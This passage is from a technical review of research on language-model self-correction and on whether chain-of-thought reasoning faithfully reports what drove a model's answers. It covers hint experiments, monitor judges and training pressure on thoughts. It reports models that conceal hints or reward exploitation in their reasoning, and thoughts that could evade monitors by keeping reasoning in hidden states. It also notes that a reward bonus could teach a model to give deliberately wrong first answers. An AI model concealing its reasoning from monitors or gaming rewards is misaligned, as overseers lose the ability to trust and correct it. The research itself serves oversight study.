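| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5, revising only answers the key marks wrong | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, deciding for itself | 74.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4, revising only answers the key marks wrong | 97.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, deciding for itself | 89.0 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, the model never changes a right answer, so its score cannot fall. Even random guessing would then look like self-correction on a five-choice test. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong. Two different random guesses among the four remaining options would, on average, fix half of these errors and raise the score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with the key.

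GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its CommonsenseQA score when it revised its answers without the answer key. The wrong options in that benchmark often look plausible, and the instruction to find problems with its answer implied that there were some. With a neutral prompt, which said the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", Llama 2's score on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round. None of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried improved on the accuracy of the first answers.

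Huang and colleagues also found that some published gains shrink or disappear against a better baseline. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. One Self-Refine task asked the model to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and refinement had raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. The original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first draft included 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

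### The arithmetic of repairing and spoiling

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. It then checks all of them, repairs 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 7, which leaves 69. In general, if $a$ is the share of right answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $s$ the share of right answers spoiled, the new share is

$$a' = a(1 - s) + (1 - a)\,r$$

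*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures self-correction by these two abilities, calling $1-s$ the confidence level and $r$ the critique score. The check pays off only if

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To raise accuracy from 70%, the repair rate has to be more than 2.3 times the spoil rate. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, it has to be more than 21 times the spoil rate. A better model therefore needs a much more reliable check, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

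If the rates stay the same each time the model repeats the check, accuracy moves towards $r/(r+s)$, which is 67% in the example. A model that started at 70% would fall to that level, and one that started at 40% would rise to it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes constant rates and reports experimental support.

### SCoRe: training the second attempt

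Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change the two rates by training. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of correction. When the examples contained only successful repairs, the model still changed right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. In another version, they paired wrong answers with right ones and added examples in which a right answer stays the same. That model's revisions no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of old mistakes also made a model better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones.

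Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on attempts that the model makes during training. It has two stages:

1. Reward the second attempt, and penalize the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. This discourages it from simply perfecting one answer and repeating it.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

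With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Such a bonus could train a model to give wrong first answers so that it can correct them. That doesn't seem to have happened in mathematics, because first-attempt accuracy rose too.

The table shows results on the 500 problems of MATH500. Every figure is a percentage of all 500. The prompt for the second attempt said that there might be an error, but not whether there was one.

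| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 correct ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the corrected answers, the model had first calculated the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. On its second attempt, it reduced the factors modulo 7 before multiplying them and got the correct remainder, 3.

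Kumar and colleagues report that revising its answers lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training, an improvement of 15.6 points. Nearly all of this, 14.4 points, came from the model learning to leave right answers alone. The original model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, while the SCoRe model changed only 2%. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

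The researchers also trained a model in the same way to answer only once, and it scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher. Revising can still be a good use of computation. When the model generated 32 solutions per problem, a plain vote over them raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When it instead generated 16 and revised each once, a vote over the revised solutions raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

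### "Wait" and "aha" in reasoning models

Reasoning models check their work inside the chain of thought, without a prompt for a second attempt. DeepSeek-AI tracked this by counting ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) points out that these were raw counts. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training, so the counts would have risen even if the model had checked no more often for a given length of text. A word count also doesn't show whether the checks changed anything.

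In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what the checks changed. They collected 3,427 outputs on five sets of mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked every line where the reasoning model arrived at a possible final answer. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they reviewed. The researchers counted everything after the first answer as reflection and compared each answer with the next.

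More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. Most first answers were right, and a good check should confirm a right answer. If the model writes "wait" and fixes a step before reaching any answer, the method counts that as part of the first try, so it misses some of the most useful corrections. A few percentage points of accuracy can also matter. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so reflection had been preventing about a fifth of the errors the model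 would otherwise have made.

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from training examples that contain a lot of reflection. They made six versions of DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3-8B's solutions, cutting them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each version separately, using the same number of tokens each time. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better correction for 0.3. Reinforcement learning similarly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points but its gain from reflection by only 0.1.

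Including successful corrections in more of the training solutions made no difference either. The smaller models' chance of fixing a wrong answer on the next try stayed between about 4 and 6% as the share of solutions with a correction rose from 0 to 100%. This fits SCoRe's finding that copying corrections is a poor way to learn self-correction.

Two further studies are just as sceptical. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for changes of approach in the middle of a thought, whether or not the model had already reached an answer. These changes were rare and generally went with lower accuracy, and moments that met a strict definition of "aha" were extremely rare. The paper calls the changes harmful, but the lower accuracy doesn't prove this, since a model may also change course because a problem is hard. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), researchers prompted two models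 to reflect in a fixed format as they worked. Reflection changed the course of one of 60 runs with a Qwen model, which moved from one wrong answer to another, and none of 60 with Llama. Much of the reflection was boilerplate such as "No contradictions with earlier steps".

### Post-thinking: a verdict on finished text

In the work that introduced thinking mid-training, Tan and colleagues also trained models to judge their answers without revising them. In this method, which they call post-thinking, the model answers and then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. A program can use the verdict to choose among several answers or to withhold one.

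Their safety experiment continued pretraining a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model wrote several continuations of a web text, and a larger judge model wrote a critique and a verdict for each. Preference training then favoured the best continuation over the worst, and next-token training taught the model to write the judge's critiques. The critiques were used for training only when one continuation in the pair was safe and the other unsafe. Without this rule, almost every critique ended with the verdict "safe" as the model improved, and the model learned to give that verdict regardless of the text. It then flagged fewer than 10% of the texts in a test set where about half were unsafe.

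Across five safety tests, an average of 76.9% of the original model's continuations were safe. The same kind of training without post-thinking raised this to 91.1%, and adding post-thinking raised it another 3.5 points, to 94.6%. When the model wrote eight continuations and kept the one it judged safest, 98.2% of the kept continuations were safe. The paper's headline gain of 21.3 points compares these selected continuations with the original model's single continuations.

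For mathematics, Tan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had completed thinking mid-training. They first trained it to imitate critiques by gpt-oss-120b, on web text and then on mathematics problems. In the last stage, reinforcement learning gave the model a reward of 1 if its verdict agreed with an automatic answer checker, 0 if it disagreed and −0.1 if the model gave no verdict. Throughout, the model also received rewards for its continuations or solutions. The baseline started from the same model and had only ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

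| | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one answer | 47.7 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 32.6 |
| Baseline, majority of eight | 60.7 | 89.1 | 23.1 | 25.1 | 38.1 |
| Post-thinking, one answer | 52.3 | 82.9 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 34.0 |
| Post-thinking, highest-rated of eight | 60.9 | 87.2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Post-thinking, majority of eight | 63.1 | 89.4 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 39.1 |
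| Post-thinking, majority weighted by verdicts | 65.3 | 90.1 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 40.1 |

A single answer from the post-thinking model beats the baseline's on all five tests, even though the critique comes after the answer and can't affect it. Learning to critique answers may have made the model better at solving problems. But the model also had three training runs and the baseline had only one, and Tan and colleagues describe this as a comparison of systems that does not isolate the effect of post-thinking.

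The last three rows use the same eight answers, so they better isolate the effect of the verdicts. On four of the five tests, picking the answer the model rated highest did worse than counting votes. Using the verdicts to weight the votes added 0.7 to 2.6 points, and the gain on AMC23 was a single problem. A typical MATH500 solution took 815 tokens and a critique only 84, but the researchers sampled eight critiques per solution. With the tokens used for all the critiques, the model could have generated six or seven more solutions to vote over, a baseline the researchers did not report.

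### When a second look is reliable

A check seems most useful when it is easier than solving the problem or uses new information, such as a test result. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the model substituted a proposed value of x into the equation and rejected the answer because it did not fit. In another, it solved the problem again, made the same mistake and approved the answer. On GPQA's science questions, which the mathematics training didn't cover, the model often compared the answer with its own guess, and its verdicts were right only 51.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

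A verdict can also be useful when it isn't accurate enough to justify a revision. On GSM8K, the model accepted 95.5% of right solutions but rejected only 45.3% of wrong ones. If 17 out of 100 answers were wrong, it would flag about 8 of those and 4 of the 83 right ones. About two thirds of the flagged answers would be wrong, so it would be worth having a person check them.

The doubts that models express unprompted are a much weaker guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing gives 0.5.

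A model's thought may reveal more about whether its answer is wrong than the answer itself does. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes comparing how often a model hedges in its reasoning with how often it checks, using a separate word list for each model because their vocabularies differ. Length is a simpler signal. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) found that longer thoughts were associated with more errors. Setting aside the questions with the longest thoughts raised accuracy on the rest for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but not for OpenAI's o3, so the signal has to be tested on each model.

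Training improves the signal considerably. In their third experiment, Tan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B end its critique with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

$$R = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of being right. Averaged over five tests, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.84. A model trained only to answer correctly scored 0.61 when prompted for its confidence, lower than the 0.67 of the model before any of this training. Ordinary training for correct answers had therefore made the model's confidence less informative.

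When the researchers discarded answers with a confidence below 0.5, accuracy on the remaining ones rose from 79.1% to 82.8% with post-thinking, but only from 78.0% to 78.6% for the model trained on correctness alone. The ability also carried over to unanswerable questions, which were not in the training data. In one example, the model had to work out how many more trees died in a typhoon than survived, given only that 9 died. It wrote in its first thought that the total was missing, but still answered 9, with no sign of doubt in the answer itself. In its critique, it described its assumption as incorrect and gave the answer a 0.1 chance of being right.

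## Hint experiments: do thoughts report what moved the answer?

In the typhoon example, the model wrote in its thought that the problem lacked a number, then answered without any sign of doubt. Someone who read only the answer would not have known that the model had noticed the gap. How far a reader can rely on such thoughts depends on how closely they are connected to the answer. Researchers measure that connection in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

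### Faithful, useful, informative

A thought is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation looks understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). An explanation can be plausible and useful but still unfaithful.

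Suppose a chemistry question has four options, and a note above it says that a professor favours B. The model works through the chemistry, correctly rules out A and D, cannot decide between B and C, and picks B because of the note. In its thought, however, the model presents B as the result of the calculation. The thought is useful because the model needs it to rule out two options, but it is not faithful about why the model chose B over C.

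Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as the ability of a monitor (a person or program observing the model) to predict properties of interest about the model's behaviour, so it depends on both the monitor and the model. Suppose the model had mentioned the professor in its thought but added that its own analysis also led to B. The thought would still be partly unfaithful, because without the note the model might have chosen C. But a reader would know about the note and could ask the question again without it.

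### How a hint experiment works

Researchers usually don't know what determined a model's answer, so they add a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the thoughts in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is

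$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases in which the thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{influenced cases}}$$

Step 3 matters because a thought that ignores a hint is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added features such as an expert's supposed opinion to prompts and found that models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the feature. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint had demonstrably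 influenced the answer.

### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random.

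The five text hints changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that contained them. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge of whether the thought in each of these cases showed the model relying on the hint as a reason for its answer. By this standard, 7,161 of the thoughts (69.7%) acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | What the model reads | Influenced cases | Acknowledged (%) |
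|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Metadata | Tags near the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

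The models acknowledged hints about cheating most often, and appeals to their own earlier answer or to an expert least often. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to write about ethical violations, whereas deferring to someone conflicts with training in independent reasoning. The contrast was even larger in an earlier test on logic puzzles, cited by Young, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

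The low figure for consistency hints may also reflect answer switches that the hints didn't cause. The sixth hint contained no text and only moved the target option to position A, yet models switched to that option in 186 of its 5,976 runs. If models switch at roughly that rate whenever a prompt changes slightly, up to 186 of the 650 consistency cases may have had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, a thought that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate. Repeating each question several times without a hint would show how often models switch anyway.

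Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints. Size explained almost none of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B have the same number of parameters, but QwQ acknowledged 56.3% of the hints and OLMo 81.0%. Young attributes such differences to training. The newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did score higher than the older ones, but 12 models that differ in so many ways are too few to establish the cause.

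Young also searched the thoughts and final answers separately for words such as "professor" or "grader". On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of thoughts but only 28.6% of answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thoughts and in none of its answers. *Lie to Me* calls this suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt only told the models to select one answer and did not ask for an explanation. Still, people who see only the answer, as many users of Claude, GPT and Gemini models do, would miss most of these mentions.

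### The judge changes the ranking

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests. The judge's criteria also differed, and Young tested the effect of such criteria separately in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026).

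There, three automatic judges assessed the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for 38 text patterns found acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4%. A two-stage judge, which accepted every pattern match and had three language models vote on the remaining cases, found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. The pattern program's overall figure is doubtful because its rates for the five hint types average about 82%. The table compares the other two judges, with each model's rank in brackets.

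| Model | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Two-stage judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 89.9 (1) | 97.6 (2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 769 | 84.9 (2) | 94.7 (5) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 81.0 (3) | 71.9 (9) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 750 | 75.3 (4) | 96.0 (3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8 (5) | 94.8 (4) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1 (6) | 91.2 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3 (7) | 98.9 (1) |
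| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8 (8) | 75.1 (8) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9 (9) | 67.4 (10) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9 (10) | 80.2 (7) |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3 (11) | 66.5 (11) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7 (12) | 37.1 (12) |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first in faithfulness according to one judge and seventh according to the other. The companion paper's figures contradict the statement in *Lie to Me* that the rankings stay stable across judges.

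The two judges differ most on the professor hint, where the two-stage judge accepted 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9%. Only the two-stage judge found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude found one in 2. In a typical example, the thought mentions that the professor suggested B, then describes an analysis that also arrives at B. The pattern search detects the mention of the professor and accepts the case. Claude rejects it because the thought gives the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer.

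Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures whether the thought mentions the hint and the other whether it presents the answer as depending on it. For faithfulness, the second, stricter reading seems right. These cases are in the sample because the answer changed when the hint appeared, so a thought that attributes the answer to analysis alone is probably wrong about the cause. For monitorability, a mention may be enough, because the reader then knows what to check. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions. Nobody has compared these judges with human readers on the same cases.

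Hint experiments also test only the causes that researchers thought to add. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, for example when the hint affects the answer through reasoning that the thought shows.

### Altering the thought instead

The reasoning-swap test in the file-lock experiment checked for a different link by changing the thought to see whether the action changed too. Lanham and colleagues had used several tests of this kind on question answering in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), they argued that if a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought, the reasoning came after the fact and there is no strong reason to trust it. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, possibly because larger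 models can answer more questions correctly without a chain of thought.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, published in October, tested this explanation by changing the language. Models have read far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they can recall fewer facts in it. The researchers gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 1,347 MMLU questions in eight languages. They then changed the chain of thought, for instance by replacing one word with its opposite, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell:

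$$\Delta \log p = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, thought}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, altered thought})$$

On questions that mostly required knowledge, the wrong word noticeably shifted the probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Reliance did not rise this way on mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer whatever the language.

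Only 35% of the outputs in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the two languages' averages partly cover different questions. Resck and colleagues also compared only the questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. On knowledge questions, the altered word changed the answer in Yoruba but not English in 80 cases, and in English but not Yoruba in 9. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. Not every model showed the trend across languages, and Qwen2.5-7B showed essentially none on knowledge questions.

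This measure and the hint experiment can give opposite results for the same thought, because the alteration test checks whether the thought affects what comes after it, while the hint test checks whether it names a cause that came before. In the chemistry example, introducing an error into the calculation might have changed the answer, so the thought would pass the alteration test, but it would fail the hint test because it didn't mention the professor. A thought that reads "the professor says B, so B" would pass the hint test, but deleting it might change nothing, since the model could follow the professor without writing anything.

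Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used a third measure. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a mathematics problem was solvable, then checked whether the written reasoning agreed. For Qwen3-4B, the two agreed in 69.1% of cases in English and 72.8% in Greek. The researchers conclude that multilingual models are less faithful in English, but the gap is small, and only about one point for two of the other models. They also trained the probe on whether each problem was actually solvable, which may differ from what the model had internally concluded. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the language. When the prompt allowed Gemma 4 to call a problem unsolvable, agreement on unsolvable problems in English rose from 27.1% to 76.2%.

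### The argument from necessity

Following a professor's suggestion takes almost no reasoning. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue that thoughts should be more revealing when the task is hard.

The argument starts from the fact that a transformer can return a result from its top layer to the bottom only as a written token. A task that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers therefore forces the model to write down some intermediate results. A person can usually read these results, because models learn from human text and tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably need long planning. If so, part of the plan should appear in the thoughts.

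Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Hint experiments measure propensity, because the model could use the hint without writing about it. The acknowledgement rate, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence for or against the argument from necessity. The arithmetic tests by Baherwani and colleagues come closer to testing necessity, but they measure only what models can do without written reasoning.

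The argument has several gaps, most of which Korbak and colleagues point out. It implies only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, so a model could write out a harmless-looking part and keep the rest in its hidden states. Models write readable reasoning because they were trained on human text, and long reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency. Some harmful actions need little reasoning. A model that can do more steps internally also has to write fewer of them down, and one that uses continuous thoughts might not need words at all.

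### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI's evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) go beyond hints. Some add a hint or another change and test whether a monitor can detect its influence. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task. The paper also checks that the evaluations can detect simple models trained to have obscure thoughts.

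Monitors that read the thoughts did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer thinking made models easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought longer could roughly match a larger one that thought briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but cost more to run. Results were poor on a sycophancy test, which fits Young's low figures for the professor hint. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the new thought as well as the new answer.

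OpenAI also tracked monitorability across two large reinforcement learning runs and found little change. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and said the model can do far more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its thoughts remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

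These disclosures support the objection that the boundary moves, but they don't identify the cause. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers in a loop, which would allow more steps between written tokens, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman also note that the companies rely mostly on private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare.

### Training pressure on thoughts

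When training rewards only the final answer, a thought can contain anything that leads to a good answer. Korbak and colleagues see this as a reason to expect candid thoughts, but it doesn't guarantee them. Young reports a finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that such training made models acknowledge hints only modestly more often before the improvement levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

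Rewarding or penalizing the thoughts is also risky, because a model penalized for thoughts that contain bad intentions may learn to leave out the intentions and keep the behaviour. Training the answer to look good may also change the thoughts indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

Even a penalty on length can affect whether a model mentions misleading cues. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried eight ways of changing how Qwen3-4B reasons and found that longer responses tended to mention these cues more often (correlation 0.63). Young found no consistent link between length and acknowledgement across 12 models, so the relation may hold only within a model.

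In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with shorter thoughts. Another model scored the thoughts from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed and whether a person could follow it. On GPQA, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

They then tried to reverse the loss by rewarding thoughts that carry information about the model's own output. For a question $x$, the model writes $n$ thoughts $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each with an output $o_i$. The reward is

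$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens and $\bar{p}_i$ is the probability of that output averaged over all $n$ thoughts. Suppose the model writes two thoughts, and the one-token output "B" has a probability of 0.8 after its own thought and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If "B" had a probability of 0.8 after both thoughts, the reward would be zero, because the thought would add nothing to what the question already implies.

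This training recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. A second constraint limited how much the model could change the way it turns a given thought into an output, which discourages it from developing a private code.

But a thought can be highly informative about an output without faithfully reporting what caused it. The chemistry thought that ends in B without mentioning the professor could earn the full reward. The model that scores the thoughts has the same limitation, since it can check whether the written reasoning is complete but not whether the first model used it. Anwar and colleagues report that faithfulness improved along with their gains, so the two may often improve together in practice.

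### What this means for Quiet-STaR

Quiet-STaR also rewards a thought for helping to predict the text that follows, but that text comes from a web page. The reward has no term for truth, readability or faithfulness. For example, the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult" nearly continues the text, and it helped to predict "trickiest" without giving any reason for that word.

The argument from necessity applies only weakly here because no long chain of reasoning has to pass through these thoughts. Each thought has only 8 to 16 tokens, the model discards it after a few predictions, and the mixing head can bypass it.

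Zelikman and colleagues consider it impossible to know whether the thoughts are faithful, and wrote that it is unclear what anyone should use them for apart from improving predictions. They also warned that nothing prevents the model from learning harmful or biased reasoning if it helps. With later methods, researchers could partly check faithfulness by swapping the released model's thoughts and measuring how its predictions change, or by adding a hint and checking whether the thoughts mention it. These tests could expose an unfaithful thought but could not prove that a thought is complete.

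One of the paper's examples could easily mislead a reader. The paper prints a thought from a CommonsenseQA question, then explains that the model produced it while still reading the question and did not use it to predict the final answer.
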